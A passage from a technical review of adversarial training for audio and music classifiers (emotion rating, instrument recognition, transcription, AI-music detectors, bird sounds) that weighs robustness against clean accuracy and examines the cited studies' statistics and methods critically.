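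For individual excerpts, all the models' ratings stayed well within the range from 0 to 1 on clean music, but the attack pushed the ordinary bottleneck model's ratings for tension and tenderness far outside that range. After adversarial training, its ratings under attack stayed much closer to the original predictions. For anger and energy, the attacked predictions looked more alike across the models, so the benefit of adversarial training probably differs between emotions.

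Some of the measured gain may come from avoiding out-of-range ratings, which a simple limit would also have removed. The network's last layer does not limit its output, and the published predictions were not limited afterward. Setting every rating below 0 to 0 and every rating above 1 to 1 would keep any single error from exceeding 1. Repeating the measurement with outputs limited in this way would show how much of the gain remains.

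The team's significance tests don't cover adversarial training. They compare the interpretable model with the ordinary direct model, t(359) = 13.04, and with the ordinary bottleneck model, t(359) = 12.10. The 359 degrees of freedom imply 360 pairs of values, most likely one for each of the 36 test excerpts in each of the ten runs. Those values aren't independent, because every run uses the same excerpts and a single network produces all 36 values in a run.

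The evidence is weaker than t = 13.04 suggests, because the 360 pairs are not all independent and the ordinary models varied a lot between runs. With 360 pairs, that t means the average difference is about 0.69 standard deviations. If the differences depended only on the excerpt, there would be 36 independent observations and t would be about 4.1, which is still strong evidence. If they depended only on the run, there would be ten independent observations, t would be about 2.2 and p about 0.06, which is above the team's threshold of 0.025. The actual strength of the evidence is between these two cases.

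The choice of attack also limits the result. The team used the same algorithm and budget in training and testing, and the large step leaves every value of the perturbation at +0.001 or −0.001 after each iteration. A model may learn to resist these perturbations but stay weaker against ones that an attack with smaller steps or several random starting points would find. The measured errors are therefore lower bounds on the worst-case error within the budget.

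The attack also seems to have been reasonably strong, since it ran 20 times longer in testing than in training and the team chose its settings by a grid search on the validation excerpts. They don't say which model they used for this search, though, and the best settings against an ordinary model may not be the best against a retrained one.

### Robustness from musical descriptors

On this dataset, the interpretable model was about as robust as the models adversarially trained with a 50-step attack, although it was trained with musicians' ratings and no adversarial examples. It also matched the adversarially trained direct model's correlation of 0.67 on clean data, and its training required less computation because it didn't generate attacks.

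The bottleneck model has an identical seven-number layer and was fragile, so the layer can't be the reason. The difference is the training on musicians' ratings. Hoedt and colleagues had expected a model that focuses on meaningful features to react less to irrelevant changes, and the result is consistent with this.

The extra training labels are another possible explanation. The interpretable model learned from descriptor ratings that the black-box models never received, taken from a dataset of 5,000 snippets. Predicting more things at once can make a network rely less on fragile features, even if the extra labels have no musical meaning to people. A control model trained on the same number of extra labels without clear musical meaning, such as the album each snippet comes from, would separate the two explanations.

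Test data may also have leaked into training. The descriptor dataset contains all 360 soundtrack excerpts, including those in the emotion test set, and the team doesn't say whether they removed the test excerpts before training on the descriptors. If they didn't, the interpretable model had already learned to describe the music it was tested on, which might make its ratings of that music more stable.

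In preliminary experiments, Hoedt and colleagues adversarially trained the interpretable model, which uses musical descriptors. This made it even more robust but further reduced its performance on clean examples. They note that their study covers only one model and one task.

### Filters on instrument notes

Dettmer and colleagues used adversarial training to make classifiers work with other microphones and in other rooms, rather than to stop malicious attackers, whom they expect to be few outside security applications. Their attack applies one constant gain to each frequency band. Bob Sturm had used random filters on genre classifiers, but Dettmer and colleagues calculate theirs from the network's gradients.

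The filter attack is weaker than an ordinary attack, which can edit every cell, because it changes a band's gain in all frames at once. Suppose the gradient in one band is 0.5, 0.2 and −0.9 in three successive frames. An ordinary attack would raise the band in the first two frames and lower it in the third. The filter attack adds the three gradients, gets −0.2, and lowers the band's gain in all three frames, although this makes the first two easier for the network. It does this for every band at each step, and stops when the network makes a mistake or after a fixed number of steps.

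The team tested a transformer called PaSST and a convolutional network called CNN14, both pretrained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds. The music task was to recognise the instrument playing each note in NSynth, a set of 305,979 single notes from commercial sample libraries. The team ran the same experiments on 50 kinds of environmental sound (ESC-50) and 35 spoken words (SpeechCommands). For each network and dataset, they trained five ordinary models using common augmentations such as random gain and mixing recordings together.

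The ordinary models made many more errors under the filter attack, even when the filters were limited to small changes. Calculated filters fooled them more often than randomly chosen ones in every combination of model and dataset except CNN14 on NSynth, where the difference was not significant. NSynth was the only musical dataset, so it remains unclear whether calculated filters are much more effective than random ones on notes, and therefore whether training with random filters, which takes far less computation, would help about as much.

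### How strong are the filters?

The effect of a gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε on the sound depends on what the gain multiplies. Dettmer and colleagues don't say whether they scale the spectrogram before or after taking the logarithm. They note that multiplying a spectrogram by a filter is equivalent to convolving the waveform, as a microphone or a room does. That equivalence fails after the logarithm, so they probably apply the gains before it. The spectrogram could hold either magnitudes or energies, and the same gain changes the level by half as many decibels if it multiplies energies.

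| ε | Range of gains | Change per band, if magnitudes | Change per band, if energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.9 to +0.8 dB | −0.5 to +0.4 dB |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −6.0 to +3.5 dB | −3.0 to +1.8 dB |
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.9 | −20 to +5.6 dB | −10 to +2.8 dB |
| 1.0 | 0 to 2 | silence to +6.0 dB | silence to +3.0 dB |

At ε = 0.1 the filter changes each band by less than 1 dB, which is close to the smallest difference people can hear and smaller than the differences between many microphones. If this reading is right, the team's finding that the ordinary models were already vulnerable at small budgets is striking.

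If the gains were applied after the logarithm instead, a gain of 1.1 would turn a cell at −40 dB into −44 dB and one at −10 dB into −11 dB. This would stretch the contrast between loud and soft cells, which no microphone does, so the gains would no longer correspond to real recording conditions.

At ε = 1 the attack can silence any recording by setting every gain to zero, which makes all recordings identical. The network then gives the same answer for every note and is right only for notes with that label. Neither the gradient attack nor the random search found this filter reliably, so measured accuracy at ε = 1 is higher than the true worst case. The same may be true to a lesser degree for budgets just below 1.

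A strong filter can also change the correct label. Listeners recognise an instrument partly by the relative strength of its harmonics, which the filter alters. If a filter cut some bands of a clarinet note by 20 dB and boosted their neighbours, a musician might hesitate to call the result a clarinet. A network that ignored such changes would have to ignore some of the information that distinguishes instruments.

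Real microphones and rooms also tend to affect neighbouring frequencies similarly, at least over broad ranges, but the attack sets each of PaSST's 128 bands independently. Dettmer and colleagues suggest using fewer bands or choosing only among filters that model particular devices and rooms. They publish listening examples and report that the filters are hard to notice at small ε, but they ran no listening test.

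### What filter training achieved

Dettmer and colleagues trained PaSST adversarially on each dataset with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. They then attacked each resulting model with a range of budgets and plotted its accuracy against attack strength.

The retrained models were much more accurate under attack than the ordinary ones on all three datasets, even when trained with a small budget. Their accuracy still fell once the test budget exceeded the training budget. Models trained with large budgets resisted strong filters better but lost a little accuracy on clean recordings. Dettmer and colleagues describe this loss as slight and acceptable for the smaller budgets, and advise choosing ε to suit the application. They plot these results as curves and give no table of accuracies.

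Each retrained model's curve comes from a single training run, while the ordinary models had five. The gap between ordinary and adversarial training appears on every dataset, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Small differences between neighbouring perturbation budgets, such as 0.3 and 0.4, are less reliable, and so is any precise estimate of the clean loss.

The team didn't retrain CNN14, which is convolutional. Many music classifiers are convolutional too, and the transformer's gain may not carry over to them because the two kinds of network can respond differently to the same training. The two types of network tested in the 2015 experiment also behaved very differently under attack.

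Attacks on ESC-50 remained the most successful after retraining. Dettmer and colleagues link this to the dataset's small size of only 1,200 training recordings. NSynth has hundreds of thousands of notes, which may be one reason instrument recognition benefited more. Most labelled music datasets are between these two in size, and a whole song is far more varied than a single note.

Adversarial training took up to ten times as long as ordinary training on the larger datasets, which suggests roughly nine attack steps per example, though the team doesn't state the number. The team tried ten budgets, so a full sweep on NSynth may have taken as long as 100 ordinary training runs. Finding a good budget for a new catalogue would take similarly long.

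Dettmer and colleagues attacked the test notes with calculated filters, but they didn't try the retrained classifier on notes recorded with other microphones or in other rooms, so the original motivation remains untested. A classifier that withstands the worst filter within a budget should also withstand a real device within that budget, if the device acts like a fixed gain per band. But such filters can't imitate the echoes that rooms add, or the noise and distortion that cheap microphones add.

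### Transcription with unlabelled music

Adversarial examples can also help a model learn from unlabelled music. *ReconVAT* (Cheuk, Herremans and Su, 2021) used them for transcription, which means writing down the notes in a recording. Transcription resembles tagging on a very small time scale, because the network decides which of 88 pitches are sounding in each short frame, and several can sound at once.

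Their method, virtual adversarial training, adds a penalty on disagreement like the second term of TRADES. The penalty needs no correct answers, so it also works on unlabelled recordings. Cheuk and colleagues start from random noise, compute the gradient of the disagreement once, and scale it separately in every frame t:

δₜ = ε · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖

Here gₜ is the part of the gradient for frame t. Scaling each frame separately gives every frame the same perturbation limit, so the change isn't concentrated in a few sensitive frames. The best ε was usually between 1 and 2. Each frame has 229 mel bands with values between 0 and 1, so an evenly spread change would move each band by about 0.07 to 0.13, which is a large perturbation at roughly a tenth of the range.

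The team also added a second network that reconstructs the spectrogram from the predicted notes. The table compares models with and without virtual adversarial training, all of which include this second network. The score is the note F1, which balances the share of predicted notes that are right against the share of true notes the model finds. A note counts as right if it has the correct pitch and starts within 50 milliseconds of the true onset. The piano models also predict onsets separately.

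| Music | Labelled pieces | Unlabelled pieces | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 139 | 967 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Piano | 23 | 967 | 66.3 | 68.2 |
| Piano | 1 | 967 | 46.3 | 60.7 |
| Strings | 8 | 104 | 55.1 | 61.0 |
| Woodwind | 6 | 21 | 45.4 | 48.2 |

Clean performance mostly improved, unlike in the emotion and instrument experiments. For the piano, the gain was larger when there were fewer labels and disappeared with 139 labelled pieces, although a stricter score that also depends on when each note ends still rose there, from 46.4 to 50.5. This pattern suggests that much of the benefit comes from the unlabelled recordings, which the models without virtual adversarial training didn't use. The experiment can't separate the effect of the perturbations from that of the extra music. A comparison with random noise in place of the calculated perturbation would help.

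The paper's main result for strings is a 22.2% improvement, from 49.9 to 61.0, but the lower score comes from a different network. Virtual adversarial training accounts for about half of the difference, and reconstruction and the change of network account for the rest. The test sets contain only four string pieces and two woodwind pieces.

Cheuk and colleagues didn't test their trained models against adversarial attacks, so it is unknown whether the models became more robust. In some existing transcription networks, accuracy fell to zero as soon as the team turned on virtual adversarial training, even if the network was already fully trained. They traced the problem to dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout made the gradient vary greatly between iterations and sometimes almost vanish, and dividing by its tiny norm then produced extreme values. Removing dropout fixed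 the problem but made those networks much less accurate. Keeping the same units off while computing the perturbation might work better.

### Music tagging

No published experiment appears to train a multi-label music tagger on adversarial examples, whether on MagnaTagATune or MTG-Jamendo. The closest match in name is *Music Auto-Tagging with Robust Music Representation Learned via Domain Adversarial Training* (2024), which uses MTG-Jamendo for pretraining and MagnaTagATune for tagging, with clean and noisy music as the two domains. Because the noise comes from recorded sounds rather than the network's gradients, a tagger trained this way may handle background noise better and still fail against an adversarial perturbation.

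The existing results don't transfer easily to tagging. Emotion models also give several outputs at once, but each is a rating that applies to every excerpt, whereas most tags don't apply to most songs. Like tagging, transcription has mostly absent labels, since only a few of the 88 pitches sound at any moment, but Cheuk and colleagues didn't test it under attack. Heinrich and colleagues' bird-sound classifiers remain the closest case with both adversarial training and attacked test recordings.

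### Detectors of AI-generated music

Detectors of AI-generated music are an obvious candidate for adversarial training, because some uploaders have a reason to fool them. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on human recordings and on music from ten generators, including Suno and Udio. They trained the open-source detectors on unaltered tracks. They then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter tracks to fool M5 and RawNet2, two detectors that take the raw waveform, and tested all 11 detectors on the altered tracks.

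M5 missed 1.4% of unaltered AI tracks and 2.1% of those with ordinary random noise added. After the attack it missed 92.4%, and RawNet2 missed 88.1%. The five neural detectors that take spectrograms missed between 9% and 12%. Liu and colleagues built the perturbations to fool the waveform detectors, so the spectrogram results only show how well that attack transfers to other detectors, not whether spectrogram detectors are robust. An attacker with access to a spectrogram detector could target it directly.

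Commercial detectors did poorly even without an attack. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of unaltered AI tracks, 46.2% after random noise was added and 79.4% after the PGD attack. Nobody outside the company can say why an attack on two unrelated models affected it so strongly. Liu and colleagues recommend training detectors on a wide range of altered tracks. Their results are a good starting point for testing adversarial training, since M5 and RawNet2 have much room to improve and the dataset contains over 361,000 tracks.

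For some changes, designing the detector to handle them is more direct than training on examples. A detector from the streaming service Deezer looks for regular peaks that music generators leave in the spectrum, and in the *MUSEBENCH* tests it missed 93.6% of AI tracks after changes of pitch or speed. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) removed this weakness by design in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. Playing a track faster by a factor s multiplies every frequency f by s, which is a shift on a logarithmic axis because log(s·f) = log s + log f. Their detector slides one learned filter along this axis and keeps the strongest match, wherever it occurs. The position of the match also shows how much the speed was changed.

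This works because a change of speed has a simple formula. Adversarial training is meant for calculated perturbations, which have no simple formula because they depend on the network under attack.

### The results side by side

The interpretable emotion model appears in the table for comparison, although its training used no adversarial examples.

| Task | Model | Attack in the test | Change on clean recordings | Change under attack |
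|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion rating | Direct CNN | BIM, ε = 0.001, about 32–37 dB | Correlation 0.73 → 0.67; error stays at 0.10 | Clearly smaller rise in error |
| Emotion rating | Bottleneck CNN | Same | Correlation 0.70 → 0.66; error 0.11 → 0.10 | Clearly smaller rise in error |
| Emotion rating | Interpretable CNN, ordinary training | Same | Correlation 0.67, against 0.70 for the ordinary bottleneck CNN | Rise in error close to that of the adversarially trained models |
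| Instrument recognition | PaSST transformer | PGD on one gain per band, ε up to 1.0 | Slight loss, mainly with large training budgets | Much higher accuracy, declining beyond the training budget |
| Note transcription | U-net with reconstruction | None | F1 between 0.1 points lower and 14.4 points higher, with extra unlabelled music | Unknown |
| Music tagging | No experiment found | – | Unknown | Unknown |

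## Does robustness cost accuracy on unperturbed audio?

Adversarially trained image networks nearly always label clean photographs less accurately than ordinary networks of the same design. The evidence on audio is mixed. The music emotion and instrument models performed slightly worse on clean audio. Of three studies of other sounds, one found a loss, one found no loss and one found a gain. The gain came from bird recordings, where training and test sounds differ a great deal, and most of it appeared even when the training perturbations were almost negligible.

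### Fragile cues that predict the label

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a cost is unavoidable in an artificial problem simple enough to work through by hand. Think of two classes, "guitar" and "no guitar", coded as +1 and −1. Each input has two kinds of cue:

- one strong cue, which matches the class 95% of the time and has the opposite value otherwise;
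- d weak cues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted by only η towards the correct class.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak cue points to the right class 51% of the time. Averaging all the weak cues reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak cues, since the strong cue alone would be right only 95% of the time.

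An attacker who changes every input value by ε = 0.06 can move the average of the weak cues from 0.03 to −0.03, which cuts accuracy to about 0.1%. The same change hardly affects the strong cue, whose values are +1 and −1.

No way of combining the cues avoids this. After the attack, a guitar recording with the right strong cue looks exactly like an untouched no-guitar recording with the wrong one. The classifier has to give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The strong cue is right for 95% of recordings and wrong for 5%, a ratio of 19 to 1, so each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the best possible accuracy under attack by 19 points. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% under attack, and one with 99% can reach at most 19%. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution itself.

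Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels that barely correlate with the digit, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by using only the well-correlated pixels. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

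### Ordinary errors and boundary errors

TRADES splits a network's errors under attack into ordinary errors, which occur even without a perturbation, and boundary errors, which the perturbation causes. Reducing one kind can increase the other. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, a heavier penalty on disagreement between predictions for unperturbed and perturbed images cut boundary errors from 42.3% to 31.1% of the images but raised ordinary errors from 13.0% to 18.3%.

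This split holds by definition and doesn't imply that robustness must reduce accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which it must. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the two classes alternate in stripes of width ε, so an attacker can move any input into the other class. A classifier that learns the stripes perfectly makes no errors on clean data but fails on every attacked input. One that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and no classifier can do better under attack.

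### The case that no cost is fundamental

The stripes are an extreme case, and real classes may be much further apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in four image datasets and found them far larger than the perturbations researchers normally use. They then proved that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation smaller than r.

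The proof uses a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same.

Most music should meet this condition easily. The waveforms of two unrelated songs are almost uncorrelated, so if the songs have equal norms, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that norm. Half that distance is 0.7 times the norm, while a perturbation at 40 dB is only 0.01 times the norm. The condition fails if a dataset contains the same recording under two labels, which can happen in a collection with duplicates.

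But the theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, not how to find it. The classifier needs the distance from a song to every possible recording of each class, not just to those in the training set. A new song is about equally far from all the training songs, so the nearest one is weak evidence of the new song's genre.

Measuring distances between the recordings in a dataset can't settle the question either. In the artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues, two inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak cues, which is over 60 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. Any finite dataset drawn from the problem would look well separated, yet no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the problem. Wide gaps between classes are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that a classifier can become robust without losing accuracy.

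Adversarial training might raise clean accuracy when training data are scarce. It can be seen as a demanding kind of data augmentation, since a classifier should ignore small perturbations anyway and adversarial examples use the ones that confuse it most. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training examples, adversarial training made digit classifiers more accurate on clean images, with a weaker effect on photographs. As they added examples the advantage shrank, and eventually the ordinary classifier was more accurate, even when they mixed clean images into each adversarial training batch.

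### Image research in 2026

Image researchers have much more data on this loss of accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 published robust models with ordinary ones, because papers on robustness rarely report the accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. Perturbation budgets are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

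| Images and training budget | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), maximum norm 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), maximum norm 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), maximum norm 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The right-hand column gives the better estimate of how much accuracy adversarial training loses, since it doesn't compare an older network with the best current one. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The estimate is still rough because about half of the comparisons use an ordinary model with a related design, as nobody has published a score for the exact one. About a quarter of the robust models in the largest group also trained on extra data, which may hide part of the loss.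 The newest models date from 2024.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 images with five budgets and measured its accuracy.

| Training budget | Clean images | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
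| 1/255 | 93.1 | 76.8 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 78.6 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 75.8 | 43.1 |

Training with the smallest perturbation budget lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised accuracy against attacks at 2/255 from 9% to 77%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the same budget lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Large budgets gain much less robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost.

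Several teams are trying to prevent the loss of clean accuracy. Hou and Liu built a network that takes the expected attack strength as an extra input, and it reached 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255. It presumably gets these scores with different settings of that input, so someone using it would have to guess how strong an attack to expect. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened the perturbations for training images close to the decision boundary, which improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness. Weakening them for the other images removed much of the robustness. This suggests that some of the accuracy lost in standard adversarial training brings no gain in robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still calls the trade-off "hard to handle".

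### Environmental sounds: a loss and no loss

Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, trained six deep networks to recognise environmental sounds and then retrained them on FGSM examples. The most accurate network, a 56-layer ResNet, took as input a wavelet transform of the sound, which shows energy over time and frequency much like a spectrogram, with a tonnetz chromagram appended. Tonnetz chromagrams come from music analysis and describe the harmonic relations between pitches.

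Retraining made the networks harder to fool with perturbations of limited size, but it also made all of them less accurate on clean sounds. The reported drops range from 6.89 to 29.12, which could be percentage points or percentages of the original accuracy. Either way, the largest drop is far greater than any in the later music experiments. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size can fool any classifier, and they still fooled the retrained networks more than 90% of the time.

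By contrast, Lu and colleagues report that adversarial training with APGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, made audio classifiers robust "without compromising clean accuracy". Adding CutMix, which joins pieces of two clips into one training example, made the adversarially trained classifier more robust on US8K, a dataset of city sounds.

The two studies used different attacks and budgets, so they don't directly contradict each other. The step-size rule alone is an unlikely explanation, because training on a stronger attack doesn't usually improve clean accuracy. A small budget could be the reason, as the CIFAR-10 figures suggest. A loss of one or two points could also go undetected, since an accuracy of 85% on 900 test clips has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

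### Bird sounds: a gain

Heinrich and colleagues used a task from BirdSet, a standard benchmark for bird sounds. The task's test recordings differ systematically from its training recordings. They trained on clips from Xeno-Canto, an online collection of recordings, mostly of one bird at close range. They tested on continuous recordings from stationary microphones in the field, with wind, distant calls and several species at once.

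For each of seven test sets, they trained separate classifiers on only the species in that set (21 to 132), with at most 500 recordings per species. All clips were five seconds long. They compared two networks of about 88 million parameters each. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with an ordinary final layer. AudioProtoPNet has the same convolutional layers but compares the sound with 20 learned examples, or prototypes, for each species, so that a biologist can see which ones led to a decision.

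Ordinary training was a fairly strong baseline because it already included added background noise, volume changes, masked parts of the spectrogram and mixtures of several clips. Adversarial training used all of these plus single-step perturbations, the TRADES penalty and weight perturbation.

The score is class mean average precision (cmAP), the average precision for each species averaged over all species. Music tagging researchers use essentially the same score, averaged over tags. The table lists the test sets from the largest estimated shift to the smallest. Heinrich and colleagues estimated the shift by passing training and test clips through Perch v2, a separate network for bird sounds. For each species, they measured the distance between the network's internal features for the training clips and those for the test clips.

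| Test recordings | Estimated shift | ConvNeXt, ordinary → adversarial | Prototype model, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 10,925 | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.40 |
| Europe | 8,724 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods, north-eastern US | 7,945 | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
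| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.42 |

Performance on unperturbed audio improved by an average of 0.03 for ConvNeXt and 0.04 for the prototype model, and only one of the 14 scores fell. A second version of the training, which perturbs the spectrogram to change the network's internal embedding, gave smaller gains, with average scores of 0.39 and 0.41.

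The Amazon recordings had the largest shift and some of the largest gains. Across all seven test sets, the rank correlation between shift and gain was 0.43 for the main version of the training and 0.75 for the embedding version. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.79 with seven test sets. Sapsucker Woods had a small estimated shift but the largest average gain. The European recordings had a large shift but almost no gain, perhaps because the ordinary models already did well there.

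The results are less favourable for top-1 accuracy, the share of clips in which the highest-scoring species is actually present. Averaged over the test sets, it rose only from 0.56 to 0.57 for ConvNeXt and from 0.54 to 0.57 for the prototype model. For ConvNeXt it fell from 0.61 to 0.53 on the High Sierra Nevada recordings and from 0.38 to 0.33 on the Hawaiian ones. These two sets have the smallest estimated shift, and the prototype model also did slightly worse on both. This is consistent with adversarial training lowering accuracy when training and test recordings are alike and raising it when they differ, although the gain on Sapsucker Woods again does not fit this pattern.

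For each condition, Heinrich and colleagues trained the network five times with different random seeds, reported results for the run with the lowest validation loss and gave no range for the others. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on a single test set may be due to chance. The average gain is more credible because it appears in both networks and in most places.

### A gain without much perturbation

Heinrich and colleagues chose the budget using an eighth set of field recordings, from the Powdermill Nature Reserve, and excluded this set from the final test. The table shows cmAP on these recordings without any attack.

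| Training budget ε | ConvNeXt | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

They picked ε = 0.1, which was best or joint best for both networks. In the first row of adversarial results, at ε = 0.001, ConvNeXt already had two thirds of its eventual gain and the prototype model had 70%. If the spectrograms are in decibels, as seems likely, this budget changes each cell by at most 0.013 dB. The recordings vary by far more than that, and the ordinary augmentations also change them by far more.

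A hundredfold increase in the perturbation budget then added only 0.03 to each score, so most of the clean gain must come from parts of the recipe that hardly depend on the size of the input perturbation. Two candidates are weight perturbation, which is meant to make networks generalise better, and the extra loss term. In the original TRADES, that term is zero when the clean and perturbed outputs agree. The asymmetric loss that replaces it here usually isn't, so it can influence training even when the perturbation doesn't change the output. Heinrich and colleagues didn't run the same recipe with ε = 0, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on adversarial examples.

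### How much resistance to attack came with it

Very little, against the attack that matters most. Heinrich and colleagues attacked the test spectrograms with ten steps of PGD from one random starting point, raising the loss on the true labels. They report a performance robustness score (PRS):

PRS = exp(1 − C / A)

Here C is the cmAP on clean recordings and A is the cmAP under attack, and the score can't exceed 1. PRS falls much faster than A/C, the share of performance that survives the attack. If an attack halves the cmAP, PRS is 0.37. Rearranging the formula gives A/C = 1 / (1 − ln PRS). The percentages in the table come from this conversion and are approximate, because the published scores are averages over seven test sets. All the adversarially trained models are the main version, with a training budget of 0.1.

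| Attack | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarial | Prototype, ordinary | Prototype, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the labels, ε = 0.001 | 0.83 (84%) | 0.89 (90%) | 0.84 (85%) | 0.88 (89%) |
| On the labels, ε = 0.01 | 0.02 (20%) | 0.10 (30%) | 0.03 (22%) | 0.15 (35%) |
| On the labels, ε = 0.05 and above | 0.00 (under 18%) | 0.00 (under 18%) | 0.00 (under 18%) | 0.00 (under 18%) |
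| On the embedding, ε = 0.01 | 0.60 (66%) | 0.75 (78%) | 0.74 (77%) | 0.89 (90%) |
| On the embedding, ε = 0.05 | 0.03 (22%) | 0.27 (43%) | 0.02 (20%) | 0.56 (63%) |
| On the embedding, ε = 0.1 | 0.00 (under 18%) | 0.09 (29%) | 0.00 (under 18%) | 0.35 (49%) |

At ε = 0.01, a tenth of the training budget, the attack on the labels cut the cmAP of the adversarially trained ConvNeXt from 0.41 to roughly 0.12, and that of the ordinary ConvNeXt from 0.38 to roughly 0.08. At half the training budget, the scores of the retrained and ordinary models were indistinguishable. By contrast, an image network that Hou and Liu trained with a budget of 8/255 kept about half of its clean accuracy when attacked at that full budget.

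Catastrophic overfitting to the single-step perturbations used in training may be the cause. Like the asymmetric loss, the attack on the labels overlooks species that the network confidently rejects, so a stronger attack could lower the scores further.

The models were much more robust to attacks on the embedding than to attacks on the labels. The prototype model's explanations also became more stable. In another test, Heinrich and colleagues tried to push a sound's embedding towards a randomly chosen prototype at ε = 0.1. A score that combines the remaining performance with how far the embedding moved rose from 0.27 after ordinary training to 0.65 after adversarial training. Adversarial training clearly made the networks' internal features more stable, but an attacker with full access to a network can still make it fail.

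In this study, adversarial training therefore had separate effects on clean performance and resistance to attack. Clean performance rose even with a budget that could produce almost no resistance, and classifiers trained with a hundred times that budget were still easy to fool. A better clean score after adversarial training does not show that a classifier is secure.

### Why the answers differ

Under distribution shift, a robust classifier can be more accurate than a standard one on clean recordings, even in the artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose the test recordings come from other microphones, and the change weakens each weak cue from a mean of 0.03 to 0.01 but leaves the strong cue alone. The standard classifier, which averages the weak cues, is then right only 84% of the time, while the robust classifier, which relies on the strong cue, is still right 95% of the time.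 The two are equally accurate when the shift weakens the weak cues to a little over half their original strength.

This may partly explain the bird results, because faint cues that identify a species in close-range recordings could easily disappear in a noisy forest. In standard image benchmarks, the training and test images come from the same collection, so weak cues remain useful. But the large gain at ε = 0.001 is hard to explain this way, because a network can still use most weak cues when training perturbs them so little.

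The two studies also differ in perturbation budget and training recipe. On CIFAR-10, the loss in clean accuracy grew from two to eleven points as the budget rose, but the audio studies measure their budgets in units that don't convert easily. Sallo and colleagues used plain FGSM training, which has no protection against overfitting. Heinrich and colleagues used a penalty on disagreement, a loss designed for rare labels, and weight perturbation. Each of these could change the clean score by itself, so the difference between the two studies reflects their whole recipes more than the effect of adversarial examples.

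The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. In Bunzel's figures, the adversarially trained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 12 points lower than that of the best ordinary network, but under 8 points lower than that of a similar one. The loss looks smaller still if the ordinary model is badly tuned. Heinrich and colleagues' comparison was fair in this respect, because they trained both versions with the same data, augmentation and optimiser. But their ordinary models scored low on most of the bird test sets, which left plenty of room to improve.

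Dataset size is the least convincing explanation for the audio results. If adversarial training works as augmentation, it should help most when data is scarce. But the music emotion models lost clean performance with fewer than 300 training excerpts, while the bird classifiers gained with up to 500 recordings per species.

### What this means for music

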